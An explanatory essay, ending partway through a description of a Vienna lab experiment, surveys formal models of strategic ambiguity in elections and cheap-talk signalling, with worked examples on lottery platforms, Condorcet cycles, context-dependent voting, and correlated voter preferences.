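# Formal models of strategic ambiguity before audiences with divergent preferences

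## What do the models mean by an ambiguous statement?

Strategic ambiguity is the practice of deliberately leaving one's position or information unclear because doing so is advantageous. A candidate who promises "fair taxes" without naming a rate may be doing it, and so may a company director who knows that both investors and a trade union will read the same statement about profits. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of it since around 1970, and these are of two kinds. In models of elections, candidates choose how much of their position to reveal. In models of costless messages, someone who knows a fact talks to people who do not know it and who will act on what they come to believe. The subject now also applies to AI, because companies tune their chatbots against tests of political neutrality, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Political Neutrality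 as Balanced Approval*, and the people who read the answers disagree much as voters do.

The election models start from a claim in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), by the American economist Anthony Downs. *Ambiguity in Election Games* (Aragones and Postlewaite 1999) opens by quoting it: "Ambiguity thus increases the number of voters to whom a party may appeal." Downs concluded that each party in a two-party system has reason to be as equivocal as it can on every controversial issue. Because both parties are vague, neither pressures the other to be clearer. He expected candidates to be equivocal especially on the "critical issues." He also saw a second advantage in ambiguity, which is that a winner who made few specific promises can act more freely in office without breaking them. Aragonès and Neeman (1996) take up this advantage in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*.

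The idea that candidates are vague to win votes is plausible but incomplete, because voters can notice the vagueness and wonder about the reason for it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe ordinary listeners as starting from the usual meaning of the words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" A voter who asks this about a vague candidate may well conclude that she is hiding a view he would dislike. He might instead hear what he hopes to hear, but Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, saw no obvious reason why hopeful readings should outnumber fearful ones, since a voter who can read his own wishes into a vague speech can also read his opponents' wishes into it. For Page, anyone who explains vagueness as vote-seeking has to specify what voters want, how they decide, and what calculation makes vagueness look attractive to the politician. The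 models are attempts to specify these things, and describing them requires some vocabulary.

### Preferences and votes

Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Someone choosing lunch might put pizza at 1, noodles at 0.6 and salad at 0. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If a friend offers to toss a coin between pizza and salad, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so this person should take the noodles. Voters in the models evaluate candidates in a similar way. In Downs's 1957 article, *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, each citizen estimates the "utility income" he would get from each party in government and votes for the party that offers the most.

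A person is risk averse if she would rather receive a gamble's average outcome for certain than take the gamble. For example, a risk-averse person would rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. The definition only makes sense for outcomes that can be averaged, such as sums of money. Pizza and salad can't be averaged, so we can't infer anyone's attitude to risk from the lunch example.

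The median voter has as many voters on one side of her as on the other. If five flatmates want the heating at 17, 18, 20, 21 and 24 degrees, the one who wants 20 is the median. When each votes for the nearer of two proposals, 20 degrees beats any other temperature by at least three votes to two. Hindmoor's *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* sets out the theorem that rests on this result, which says that two parties that care only about votes, and can stand anywhere on a single line from left to right, both end up at the median voter's position. If one stood elsewhere, the other could win by standing right beside it, on the side where most of the voters are. The theorem assumes perfect information, which leaves a candidate no room to be vague, so models of ambiguity have to loosen that assumption somewhere.

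A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. For the flatmates, 20 degrees is one. A Condorcet winner may be the first choice of very few voters. Suppose that on film night two of the five want horror, two want a musical, and one wants a comedy, which is everyone else's second choice. The comedy beats horror three to two because the musical fans vote for it, and it beats the musical three to two because the horror fans vote for it.

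### Messages and beliefs

The standard example for costless messages is a job interview. In Farrell and Rabin's version, a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One job requires high ability, and people of lower ability are better at the other. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco doesn't and initially considers high and low ability equally likely. Sally's ability is the state, the fact that the speaker knows and the audience does not, and whatever she says about it is the message.

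Rayco updates when it revises its odds after hearing Sally, just as someone who sees a colleague walk in with a wet umbrella thinks rain more likely than before. The odds before the evidence are the prior belief, and the odds afterwards are the posterior. Sally's case is harder than the umbrella's because she chooses her words knowing that Rayco will update on them.

Her words are also cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, define this as a claim that nobody can verify, that binds no one and that costs nothing in itself to make. A dinner guest's praise of the soup fits the description. Such a claim matters only through what it makes the audience believe. (Farrell and Gibbons use it to study how a second listener can make a speaker more credible to the first, or less.)

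An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only what they do. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. In a game with messages, the listener's beliefs must also fit what the speaker does.

Now suppose that an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and be bored in the other, while a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one. She has no reason to lie, so she tells the truth, Rayco believes her, and she gets the right job. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different states produce different messages, so the audience learns the state.

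If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the message is the same, or equally uninformative, in every state, so Rayco has to rely on its prior. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, filling the demanding job correctly is worth 1 to Rayco, filling the other correctly is worth 3, and a mistake is worth nothing. If high and low ability are equally likely, giving Sally the demanding job is worth 0.5 to Rayco on average and giving her the undemanding one is worth 1.5, so she gets the undemanding job even if she truthfully claims high ability.

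A pooling equilibrium exists even in the friendly version of the game, where Sally has no wish to lie. If Rayco ignores whatever she says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this babbling. Farrell and Rabin reasonably consider it an absurd prediction for two parties who share a language and have no conflict of interest. But the mathematics alone does not rule it out, so in these games and the models built on them, any claim that a message will inform its audience also depends on an assumption about how people use and interpret words.

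### Six answers about a minimum wage

Suppose a city has a minimum wage of $12 an hour, and the mayor, who is running for re-election, could leave it there or raise it to $15 or $18. Her office also holds an unpublished study of how many jobs would be lost if the wage rose to $15, somewhere between none and 3,000. Voters don't know what she will do or what the study found. A reporter asks her whether the wage should go up. Most people would call the six replies below vague, but a listener learns something different from each.

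A mayor running for re-election might say she is torn between leaving the minimum wage alone and raising it to $18. If voters settle on even odds, she has a lottery platform, a campaign position that voters read as a probability distribution over policies. They have learned that a $15 wage is unlikely, and how likely the other two options are. A clear platform is the special case in which one policy has all the probability. The idea comes from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, whose 1972 paper *The Strategy of Ambiguity* treats a vague candidate as a gamble that voters may accept or refuse. Aragones and Postlewaite also use lotteries, but theirs consist of voters' beliefs about what the candidate truly prefers, so her record limits the lotteries she can offer. A mayor who has voted for higher wages for ten years cannot convince voters that the odds are even, however vague her speeches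 are.

(Decision theorists use the word "ambiguity" for something else, a gamble whose probabilities are unknown, like a draw from an urn when nobody has said how many of the balls are red. A lottery platform has definite probabilities in the voter's mind. The urn sense plays no part in what follows.)

Or she says, "I will raise it, to somewhere between $15 and $18." This statement keeps a set of policies open. Aragonès and Neeman model platforms this way. They assume that candidates do not lie, so she cannot choose $12, but she may choose anything within the range. A platform in their model has a centre, which is the candidate's ideology, and a size, which is her ambiguity. Voters treat the two roughly as the mean and the variance of what she will do in office. The statement itself gives no probabilities, so a restaurant owner may expect $15 while a union organiser expects $18, and both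 expectations fit what she said. A range is also the easiest form of ambiguity to use in a survey, because a researcher can widen or narrow it at will. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) did their experiments on imprecise positions of this general kind.

She could also talk about safe streets and the new hospital and barely mention wages. Page thought that much political vagueness took this form, and that the lottery theory could explain only some of what politicians do. He thought candidates put little emphasis on divisive matters so that voters will judge them on things nearly everyone wants, such as peace, prosperity and honest government. A listener learns almost nothing about her wage policy and, if the tactic works, also stops thinking about wages when he decides how to vote. That second effect has no counterpart in a lottery, which changes his odds but not the importance of the issue. However,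 *The Revelation Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns* describes voters as less inclined to support a party if they do not know its policy on an issue that is already prominent. A mayor who avoids the wage question when everyone is arguing about wages may lose even the minority who would have agreed with her.

The next two replies concern the study. Asked what it found, she says, "We have looked at this very carefully, and every job in this city matters to me." She would have said this whether the study had found no losses or 3,000. Because her message is the same in every state, a listener who understands this keeps the odds he had. "The study found no job losses at all" is precise, but it is just as uninformative if she would say it regardless, as Sally's "my ability is high" was once she wanted the better-paid job whatever her ability. A statement is informative only if the speaker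 would have said something else had the facts been different. Candidates' statements about their own intentions can also be uninformative. Aragones and Postlewaite cite a 1992 result by Joseph Harrington in which all candidates make the same announcement, because anyone whose announcement put him at a disadvantage could copy his rival's.

Suppose that she says instead, "The losses would be modest," and that everyone in the city takes "modest" to mean fewer than 1,000. This is a coarse message, one that narrows the state to a range. If a listener at first thought every figure from 0 to 3,000 equally likely, his best guess falls from 1,500 to 500, though he still cannot tell 200 from 900. Her "$15 to $18" was also a range, but it was a promise about her own conduct, whereas this is a claim about a fact, and nothing binds her to tell the truth. Listeners can still have reason to believe her,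 as Farrell and Rabin explain using an argument that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel made in 1982. If a speaker who wants to distort the truth a little gave an exact figure, listeners would discount it, and she would respond by distorting it more. If listeners take only broad claims seriously, she can't distort the truth just a little. She must either report the right range or move to the next one, which may be a bigger distortion than she wants.

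Last, she might answer with two short paragraphs. In the first, she says that rents have risen faster than pay and that better-paid workers change jobs less often. In the second, she says that small restaurants run on thin margins and would cut hours. She adds that reasonable people weigh these things differently. This is a two-sided answer, which states the case for each side in specific terms without choosing between them. Stray and colleagues had an AI model write answers in this form, with one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence on tradeoffs, and called them "balanced". They distinguish such an answer from a refusal, which may have no slant and still earn less approval than some other reply. It also differs from what the persuaders in Downs's article say, since they state nothing false but pass on only the facts that suit their cause. Whether a two-sided answer is vague depends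 on what the listener wanted to know. He learns nothing about the mayor's plans, because she could give the same answer whether she meant to stay at $12 or go to $18. But if he was trying to make up his own mind about the minimum wage and had heard only one side, it may be the most informative answer she could have given.

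## Why should a vague platform lose votes, and what overturns that result?

A candidate with a lottery platform asks voters to gamble on her, while her rival may offer a definite one. In the simplest model she loses if voters mind large disappointments much more than small ones. Yet vague candidates often win. Tomz and Van Houweling list Andrew Jackson in 1828, Jimmy Carter, the elder George Bush and Barack Obama among the American presidents who were vague on important issues when they ran. They may have won for other reasons, but it is hard to believe that vagueness was a mistake for all of them.

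### What a gamble costs

Suppose the deciding issue in an election is what share of dental bills the state should pay, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each voter has a favourite share, and his loss from any other share is the square of the distance between the two. A voter who wants 0.2 loses 0.01 if the state pays 0.3 and 0.09 if it pays 0.5, so tripling the distance multiplies his loss by nine.

One candidate promises a policy of 0.5. The other is vague, and voters think she is equally likely to favour 0.2 or 0.8, which also average 0.5. Suppose a voter wants 0.2, and his loss is the squared distance between that and the policy he gets. With the vague candidate, his loss is 0 if she favours 0.2 and 0.36 if she favours 0.8, so his expected loss is 0.18. With the clear candidate, it is 0.09. He therefore votes for the clear candidate, even though the vague one has an even chance of giving him exactly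 what he wants.

The same thing happens with every voter. Call a voter's favourite policy b, the policy the lottery produces x, and the lottery's mean μ. The distance x − b equals (x − μ) + (μ − b), and its square is

(x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)(μ − b) + (μ − b)².

Now average this over the lottery. The first term becomes the variance. The middle term disappears, because x equals μ on average, and the last term is the same whatever x turns out to be. So

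expected loss = (μ − b)² + variance.

The first part is what the voter would lose if he got the mean for certain. The variance is the additional loss from vagueness, and it is the same for voters on the left, on the right and in the centre because it does not depend on b. In the dental example this additional loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the clear candidate wins every vote.

A vague candidate can still beat a rival who chooses a bad position, but her vagueness loses her votes. If the rival promises 0.7, a clear promise of 0.5 would attract everyone who wants less than 0.6, while the lottery attracts only those who want less than 0.375.

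Any risk-averse voter prefers the certain mean, so the result does not require quadratic losses. If losses are instead proportional to distance, voters at 0.2 or below and at 0.8 or above are indifferent between the lottery and a certain 0.5, and everyone in between prefers the certain policy.

### When a coin toss beats the compromise

The economist Richard Zeckhauser came up with the idea of putting lotteries to a vote, thinking more about committees and clubs than campaigns. In *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (1969), he imagines a club of 101 members that has to choose one entertainment for everybody. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet, and one loves musicals. The football fans like a musical barely more than ballet, and the ballet fans like it barely more than football. The musical beats either alternative in a two-way vote, but a coin toss between football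 and ballet beats the musical by 100 votes to one.

Zeckhauser works out how little voters must like a compromise before a majority prefers a lottery between the two extremes. He considers three voters, one on the left, one on the right and one in the middle, who each score their first choice 100 and their last choice 0. No such lottery can beat the middle option if the left and right voters' scores for it add up to more than 100. For example, if the left voter gives the middle option 70, he needs at least a 70% chance of the left option before he will accept the lottery. That leaves the right voter at most a 30% chance of her favourite, which is too little if she scores the middle option above 30. If the left voter scores the middle option 40 and the right voter scores it 20, both prefer the lottery whenever the chance of the left option is between 40% and 80%.

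*The Strategy of Ambiguity* by Shepsle applied the idea to election campaigns, where candidates compete along a line from left to right. Shepsle thought Downs was wrong to look only at where voters' favourite positions lie. Whether vagueness wins votes also depends on how quickly a voter's loss grows as policy moves away from his favourite. Suppose the loss grows steeply at first and then levels off, so that moving an already distant policy further away hardly matters to him. This voter is risk loving over the policies on one side of his favourite, meaning he would rather gamble on them than have their average for certain.

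Shepsle showed that if a majority of voters are risk loving over a range of policies that includes the median, a challenger can defeat an incumbent at the median by offering a lottery whose mean is the median (summarised in Jensen 2007, *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*). He also concluded that the slogan "don't change horses in midstream" should work for an incumbent only when voters are not risk loving on the issue in question.

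Shepsle's result requires the incumbent to take a definite position and the challenger to take a vague one. The first requirement makes some sense because an incumbent has a record. The second is odder because it forbids the challenger to make a clear promise. Shepsle called the two constraints "somewhat arbitrary" and admitted that incumbents can be equivocal too. But without some such restriction, the vague challenger's victory would not last.

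### Why no vague platform is safe

In 1972 Peter Fishburn proved that a lottery that gives more than one policy a chance cannot be a Condorcet winner when voters can choose among all possible lotteries. Aragones and Postlewaite explain that this holds for any set of policies and for almost any preferences that fit expected utility. Under these conditions, either a single policy offered with certainty beats every alternative or nothing does.

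The idea behind the proof in *The Theory of Social Choice* (Fishburn 1973) is to start with an even lottery between two policies, A and B, and shift the odds slightly, to 51–49 in favour of A. Any voter who dislikes this shift would like a shift of the same size towards B, because his expected utility changes at a constant rate as the odds change. So if a majority prefers the even lottery to 51–49, the same majority prefers 49–51 to the even lottery, which means the even lottery can't beat both.

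For example, suppose that in an election 40% of voters want 0.2, 20% want 0.5 and 40% want 0.8, and each voter's loss is the square root of the distance between the policy and their preferred position. The table shows losses, so voters prefer the smaller number.

| Platform | Voters at 0.2 (40%) | Voters at 0.5 (20%) | Voters at 0.8 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery on 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
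| 0.5 for certain | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.21 for certain | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The lottery beats 0.5 by 80% to 20% because both outer groups prefer it. A platform fixed at 0.21 then beats the lottery by 60% to 40%, because the voters at 0.2 prefer it and the centre voters very slightly prefer it. But 0.5 beats 0.21 by 60% to 40%, which completes the cycle.

The middle step depends on a tiny difference. The centre voters would be indifferent between the lottery and a certain 0.2, so the move to 0.21 is just enough to win them over. Real voters might not notice the difference, but in the model they always do, and two candidates who can choose any platform will keep finding ways to beat each other.

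Shepsle's restriction removes some of these moves, since the challenger may not answer 0.21 with a certain 0.5. But Shepsle notes that a lottery confined to an arbitrarily small interval around the median can beat an incumbent who has moved away from it. Here, an even lottery on 0.49 and 0.51 would win. This platform counts as vague in the model, although it is almost precise. The contest still isn't settled, because the incumbent can move again. In Jensen's summary, the challenger sometimes has a platform that beats everything the incumbent can offer, and sometimes has none.

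The Condorcet winner among definite options need not be a good choice. Fishburn describes a committee of three that has to hire one of four men. Each member thinks a different one of the first three is terrific and ranks the fourth slightly above the other two. The fourth man therefore beats each rival by two votes to one. Yet all three members would rather choose among the first three at random than hire the fourth, even though a majority would prefer him to whoever is drawn.

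One way to stop the cycling is to make voters less predictable. Asako (2019), in *Strategic Ambiguity with Probabilistic Voting*, lets candidates choose any lottery over a left, a middle and a right policy, but assumes that a better offer only raises the probability that a voter will support a candidate. The strength of preferences now matters, since a large improvement for one group can bring in more votes than a small loss for another drives away.

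Asako finds that both candidates can offer the same vague platform in equilibrium if voters are risk loving in this sense and the centre is small enough. The voters in the table fit his model. If a candidate replaces a certain 0.5 with the even lottery, the outer 80% each gain 0.16 and the central 20% each lose 0.55, which is a small net gain across the electorate. If the electorate were slightly less polarised, with more than about 23% in the centre, there would be a net loss, and the only equilibrium in which both candidates offer the same platform would be the one where both promise the middle policy.

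### Silence instead of a gamble

Page accepted that politicians are often vague, but doubted that they were offering lotteries. He thought the theory's prediction was weak because a challenger may have no winning platform. In *The Theory of Political Ambiguity* he also doubted that most voters are risk loving, and cited evidence that people do not follow expected utility even when they gamble for money. In one study, the odds that horse-race bettors seemed to have in mind matched the true odds only when the chance of winning was around 16 to 20%. If people misjudge odds even when the payouts are displayed, a candidate can hardly count on voters to infer precise odds from a speech.

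Candidates rarely state anything that a voter could turn into a probability, as Jensen notes in his account of Page. More recently, Tiemann (2025) has argued that a party's lack of clarity differs from a voter's uncertainty, and that treating both as a choice with known odds is inadequate for empirical work.

In Page's alternative, emphasis allocation, a voter scores a candidate's position on each issue and then averages the scores, giving more weight to the issues the candidate talks about most. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to everybody, and that a stand on abortion is worth 1 to those who agree with it and 0 to those who don't. A candidate who divides her speeches equally between peace and a clear stand on abortion scores 1 with half the voters and 0.5 with the rest. If she offers even odds on abortion instead, she scores 0.75 with everyone. If she talks only about peace, she scores 1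 with everyone. Because talking only about peace involves no odds, the advantage it gives her over a candidate who takes a clear stand does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

One of Shepsle's historical examples fits this account better than it fits Shepsle's own. During the 1920 presidential campaign, the Pennsylvania politician Boies Penrose said of the candidate Warren Harding, "Keep Warren at home. Don't let him make speeches." Penrose was afraid that someone would ask Harding a question and Harding would try to answer it. He was recommending silence, and nothing suggests he wanted voters to assign particular odds to what Harding would do.

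Page conceded that candidates do not fully control what a campaign is about, and that they usually have to say something about divisive issues. His theory also makes a strong assumption about voters, that they like a candidate better simply because she has changed the subject. It explains why a mayor would rather talk about hospitals than wages, but it offers no particular reason for her to say "between $15 and $18" instead of naming a figure once a reporter insists on an answer about wages.

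### Voters who compare

Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, argue that vagueness can appeal directly even to risk-averse voters. Voters in their model have quadratic losses, but they also judge each candidate by comparison with the other, just as a decent restaurant seems better next to a bad one.

The voter compares one policy that each candidate might carry out. A candidate's score is the distance from the voter to her rival's policy, divided by the sum of the two policies' distances, minus a half. If her policy is half as far away as the rival's, she gets 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. If the two are equally far away, she gets 0. Whatever she gains, the rival loses. The same gap between policies matters more when they are close to the voter. He sees a big difference between policies one and two steps away, and almost none between policies 99 and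 100 steps away.

In the earlier example, a voter who wants 0.2 chooses between a vague candidate, represented by a lottery on 0.2 and 0.8, and a rival certain to carry out 0.5. If the vague candidate carries out 0.2, she scores 0.5 in the voter's comparison of the two candidates, which is the maximum. If she carries out 0.8, she is twice as far from his ideal as her rival and scores about −0.17. Her average is therefore about +0.17 and her rival's about −0.17, a lead of a third of a point. However, the lottery's variance adds 0.09 to the voter's expected direct loss. He votes for the vague candidate if he gives the comparison a weight of more than 0.27 relative to that loss.

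By the same calculation, the voter at 0.8 also prefers the lottery, while the voter at 0.5 sticks with the clear candidate. So the lottery again wins 80% to 20% in the electorate from the table, this time among voters who are risk averse in the ordinary sense. Callander and Wilson call such a platform "straddling." It appeals to voters on both sides, but not to those very far away. To them the two candidates look alike, so the comparison matters less and the penalty for variance decides their vote.

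Straddling isn't stable under competition, because a platform aimed at the median can always beat it. Callander and Wilson also change the candidates to find a stable outcome. Their candidates want different policies, −1 and +1, and care about what happens after the election. Voters prefer policies at −1, 0 and +1, and neither candidate knows which candidate voters will find more personally appealing. Each candidate may keep up to two policies open.

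The result depends on the weight of the comparison. When the weight is at most about 0.39, both candidates choose clear platforms. Between about 0.41 and 3.96, both choose vague ones, and each keeps open the median policy and one policy on her own side. Outside these ranges, there is no equilibrium in which candidates settle on particular platforms. If candidates care only about winning, there is also no equilibrium in which they settle on vague platforms, because each could copy the other's platform and improve it slightly.

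Voters are worse off in the vague equilibrium than they would be if a rule forced candidates to be clear. With a weight of 0.5, candidates who had to be clear would promise about −0.35 and +0.35, and the median voter's loss would be about 0.13 whoever won. When candidates can be vague, each leaves open two policies, 0 and one about 0.66 away, and the median voter's expected loss rises to about 0.22. Voters reward vagueness when they compare the two candidates, so both candidates are vague and neither gains an advantage.

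The credibility of this argument depends on whether people really judge candidates this way. Much of the evidence that Callander and Wilson cite for the comparison effect comes from choices other than voting. They tested the effect on voters in a companion paper, but only with candidates who took clear positions. The weight of 0.27 in the example is also hard to interpret without measurements of typical weights.

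### Money and morals

The older explanation for vague platforms, that voters are risk loving, has never had much support from surveys. Callander and Wilson cite three studies that find voters somewhat risk averse on average. Because this is an average over many issues, voters could still be risk loving on some of them. Asako quotes Yuichiro Kamada and Fuhito Kojima, who suggested that voters may be risk averse about economic policy and risk loving about moral or religious issues. He also quotes Martin Osborne, who doubted that we can infer anything about politics from aversion to financial risk, and who found it implausible that extremists should care a great deal about small differences between moderates, as a quadratic loss implies.

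This is somewhat plausible. Half a tax cut is worth about half as much as a whole one, or more than half if each extra dollar matters less than the last. Someone who believes that abortion is killing may think a law allowing it up to twelve weeks is barely better than one allowing it throughout pregnancy. Asako also mentions Richard Nixon, who in 1968 said of the Vietnam War only that he had a plan, when the public was almost evenly divided over escalation. But a single example is weak evidence, and a plan that nobody has seen fits Page's account at least as well.

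Positions on a moral issue are also hard to average. Nobody can say whether a twelve-week limit on abortion lies halfway between a ban and no limit, or a quarter of the way, and changing its place on the scale can change whether a voter counts as risk-averse or risk-loving. Shepsle acknowledged that the choice of units needed serious discussion, and Zeckhauser thought it "a bit farfetched" to speak of risk aversion when the options have no natural spacing.

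Zeckhauser's test avoids the problem because it depends only on how each side scores the compromise relative to its best and worst outcomes. On moral issues, strong feelings can make a voter either more or less willing to gamble. A voter who longs for his first choice will score the compromise low and accept a gamble, while one who dreads his last choice will score it high and refuse. In Zeckhauser's club example, if the football fans find ballet horrible and the musical merely dull, and the ballet fans feel the same way about football, no coin toss between the two will appeal to both groups. People who care deeply about abortion probably feel both the longing and the dread, so deep feelings alone do not imply that they would accept a gamble. They would have to care more about the gap between victory and compromise than about the gap between compromise and defeat.

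Some choices have no middle option, such as which of three cities should become a country's capital. Aragones and Postlewaite argue that in such cases even a risk-averse voter may prefer a gamble to any certain outcome except his first choice.

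## How can one vague platform attract voters who want opposite things?

The main example in Aragones and Postlewaite is the choice of a capital. The winner of an election will choose among three cities of equal size, A, B and C. Voters most want their own city to be chosen. They only slightly prefer the closer of the other two to the farther one, because either way the ministries and the jobs go elsewhere. One candidate says the capital will be B. The other rules out B and says she doesn't know whether she prefers A or C.

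Each voter's first choice is worth 1 to him, his second choice x and his last choice 0. If B is a little closer to A and to C than those two are to each other, B is the second choice of voters in both A and C. A voter in A gets x from the candidate who named B. The vague candidate offers him an even chance of A or C, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If x is below 0.5, he votes for her, as does a voter in C, and she wins two-thirds of the vote, even though B would beat either A or C by the same margin in a two-way vote.

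Her rival can't avoid losing by naming another city, because she can rule that one out instead. She doesn't need even odds either. As in Zeckhauser's three-voter example, she wins if A and C each have a probability above x.

Aragones and Postlewaite call preferences "intense" when x is below one half. If the options were evenly spaced sums of money, a voter with such preferences would be risk loving. But cities can't be averaged, so a voter who is cautious about money may still take this gamble.

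### How vague a candidate can be

Aragones and Postlewaite assume that promises don't bind the winner, who chooses the city she likes best. Voters treat her campaign statements only as evidence of which city that is. Her voting record, running mate and endorsements are also evidence. The model represents this evidence with one number for each candidate, the minimum probability that voters will assign to her true favourite whatever she says.

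A small doubt about what she wants can win the election when voters barely distinguish between their second and last choices. Suppose she favours A and can't get voters to put its chances below 70%. Voters in C then have at best a 30% chance of getting their city, but that is enough for them to prefer her to a guarantee of B if x is below 0.3. If x is below 0.1, even a 10% chance is enough.

Her rival can also become vague. Suppose x is 0.3, and voters give her at least a 60% chance of choosing A. She leaves the other 40% on C. If her rival promises B for certain, voters in C get 0.3 from him and 0.4 from her, and he loses. If he instead gives them a 20% chance of C, they get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 from him, and he wins with the votes of B and C. But if she can lower the chance of A to 50%, and he can't lower the chance of B below 80%, she wins again, because voters in A and C each get 0.5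 from her and at most 0.44 from him. In both cases the winning platform is vague. If both candidates can change voters' expectations a lot, neither has a platform that the other can't beat, as in Fishburn's result.

Aragones and Postlewaite also consider candidates who don't know x but think low values more likely than high ones. They assume that voters always give a candidate's true favourite a probability above one half. In equilibrium, both candidates are as vague as they can be and put all their remaining probability on C, the city neither prefers.

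The assumption about the true favourite partly serves to separate ambiguity from deception. If a candidate who favours A convinced voters that she would almost certainly choose C, Aragones and Postlewaite would call that deception. The distinction is not very sharp, because a candidate who knows she will choose A also misleads voters in C, to a lesser degree, if she leaves them believing there is a 40% chance she will choose C.

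### More parties and more cities

With enough parties, no party gains from being vague. Suppose four parties compete for the largest share of the vote in the three-city example, and each can choose any platform. If every city has a party that clearly promises it the capital, a vague party gets no votes. If some city has no such party, the least successful of the four, which has at most a quarter of the vote, could win a third by promising that city the capital. So no outcome with a vague party can last. In general, all parties are clear once their number exceeds the size of the electorate divided by the size of the smallest group of voters with the same first choice.

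More options make vagueness attractive again. If there are ten cities and only four parties, at least six cities have no party clearly backing them. A party could appeal to supporters of all six by saying that it hasn't decided on a capital but has ruled out the cities the other parties have named. At even odds, though, each of the six would have only one chance in six, so to be sure of winning their supporters' votes the party needs x to be below about 0.17 instead of 0.5. The argument is therefore less persuasive for issues with many options, unless people care about almost nothing except their first choice.

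Vague platforms do not obviously make voters worse off. With three cities and x below one half, two-thirds of voters would oppose a ban on vague platforms, since a ban would make B the capital. Aragones and Postlewaite suggest that vagueness might sometimes even benefit people who don't yet know which city they will live in. It doesn't when the cities are of equal size, because the certainty of B is worth (1 + 2x)/3 to the average voter and the gamble only (1 + x/2)/3. But if A and C each had 40% of the voters and B had 20%, the gamble would be better on average for any x below about 0.29.

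### Voters who disagree about the odds

A voter who rates a compromise closer to his preferred extreme than to the opposite one will prefer the compromise to an even gamble between the two. He may still vote for a vague candidate if he thinks the candidate is more likely to choose his preferred extreme. Tolvanen (2024), in *On political ambiguity and anti-median platforms*, shows that voters on both wings can rationally expect the same candidate to favour their side.

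The model has three policies, left, centre and right. One wing of the electorate is larger than the other, but nobody knows which, and each is equally likely to be the larger. Suppose the larger wing has 45% of the population, the smaller has 15%, and centrists make up 40%. Candidates come from the same population as voters, so a candidate is more likely to belong to the larger wing than to the smaller one. A candidate may promise one policy or promise only that she won't choose the centre. She has to keep her promise, but she chooses whichever policy she prefers among those it allows.

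Consider a left-wing voter who hears a candidate rule out the centre, and who expects candidates of both wings to talk this way. His own views are evidence about the country. He had a 45% chance of being left-wing if the left is larger and a 15% chance if the right is larger, so he now thinks it 75% likely that the left is larger. If it is, three-quarters of non-centrist candidates are left-wing. If it isn't, one-quarter are. The probability that this candidate agrees with him is therefore

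0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

A right-wing voter reasons the same way and thinks the candidate is 62.5% likely to be right-wing. The two voters' conclusions conflict, but neither has made a mistake, because they have different evidence.

Suppose both wings score the centre at 0.6, so they prefer it to an even gamble between left and right. They still vote for the vague candidate because they value her at 0.625. She gets 60% of the vote and beats a centrist whichever wing is larger. If she had named her own wing, she would have got at most 45%.

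In Tolvanen's model, hopeful readings of a vague speech outnumber fearful ones. Page saw no reason to expect this imbalance, and it doesn't require voters to fool themselves.

With p for the share of the larger wing and q for the share of the smaller one, non-centrists vote for the vague candidate as long as they score the centre no higher than (p² + q²)/(p + q)². For 45% and 15% this is 0.225/0.36, or 0.625 again. A fully rational voter would consider only the case in which his vote decides the election, and the threshold could differ if he learned something about the country from a tie among the other voters. But the vague candidate's support is 60% in either state, so a tie is equally likely in both and he learns nothing from one. Tolvanen proves that the threshold stays the same.

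The example assumes voters are so uncertain that they think the left is equally likely to be three times the size of the right or a third of its size. If the wings had 35% and 25%, the threshold would fall to about 0.51, barely better than an even gamble. A reliable poll of people's views could also break up the coalition. If everyone learned that the left was larger, both wings would think it 75% likely that the vague candidate was left-wing, and right-wing voters would abandon her unless they scored the centre at 0.25 or less. A poll of voting intentions would not break up the coalition, because 60% would support her whichever wing was larger.

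Tolvanen mentions other reasons why voters might think a vague candidate is on their side. They may interpret her promises to fit what they already believe, or get their news from people who agree with them. Before the 2016 election, close to 20% of American voters thought Donald Trump had liberal views, about twice the share for any Republican candidate since at least George H. W. Bush. Tolvanen takes this as a sign that different voters heard different things. The model requires that liberals were especially likely to see Trump as liberal, and the overall figure alone doesn't show whether they were.

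Under the same conditions, the model also has an equilibrium in which every candidate states her true position. If voters assume that anyone who rules out the centre is secretly right-wing, left-wing voters won't support her, so she gains nothing by being vague. Tolvanen finds this equilibrium less plausible because an unexpected promise of "anything but the centre" makes sense only if the candidate hopes to attract both wings, and candidates of either wing could hope for that.

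A candidate has a stronger case for being vague when her opponent is a known centrist. If she reveals which wing she belongs to, she will almost certainly lose, so she risks almost nothing by being vague.

The two ends can also be the ends of a single party. In a primary, a candidate who rejects the party's usual position without saying which way she would move might attract both its radicals and its moderates. She could then win the general election, since both groups still prefer her to the other party. But this works only if people vote for their favorite candidate at each stage. If voters think ahead, the other party can nominate a national centrist and beat her.

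### An election with coloured balls

Tolvanen, Tremewan and Wagner (2022), in *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences*, tested a simplified version of the model with 400 participants at the University of Vienna. In each round, 15 voters each received a ball from an urn of 15. Six balls were grey, and the other nine were either seven white and two black or seven black and two white, with equal probability. Each voter saw only that ball's colour, which was the colour he wanted to win. The candidates' colours came from the same urn. A candidate could promise white, grey or black, or promise "white or black" and choose between them after winning. Using colours kept party loyalties from affecting the results.

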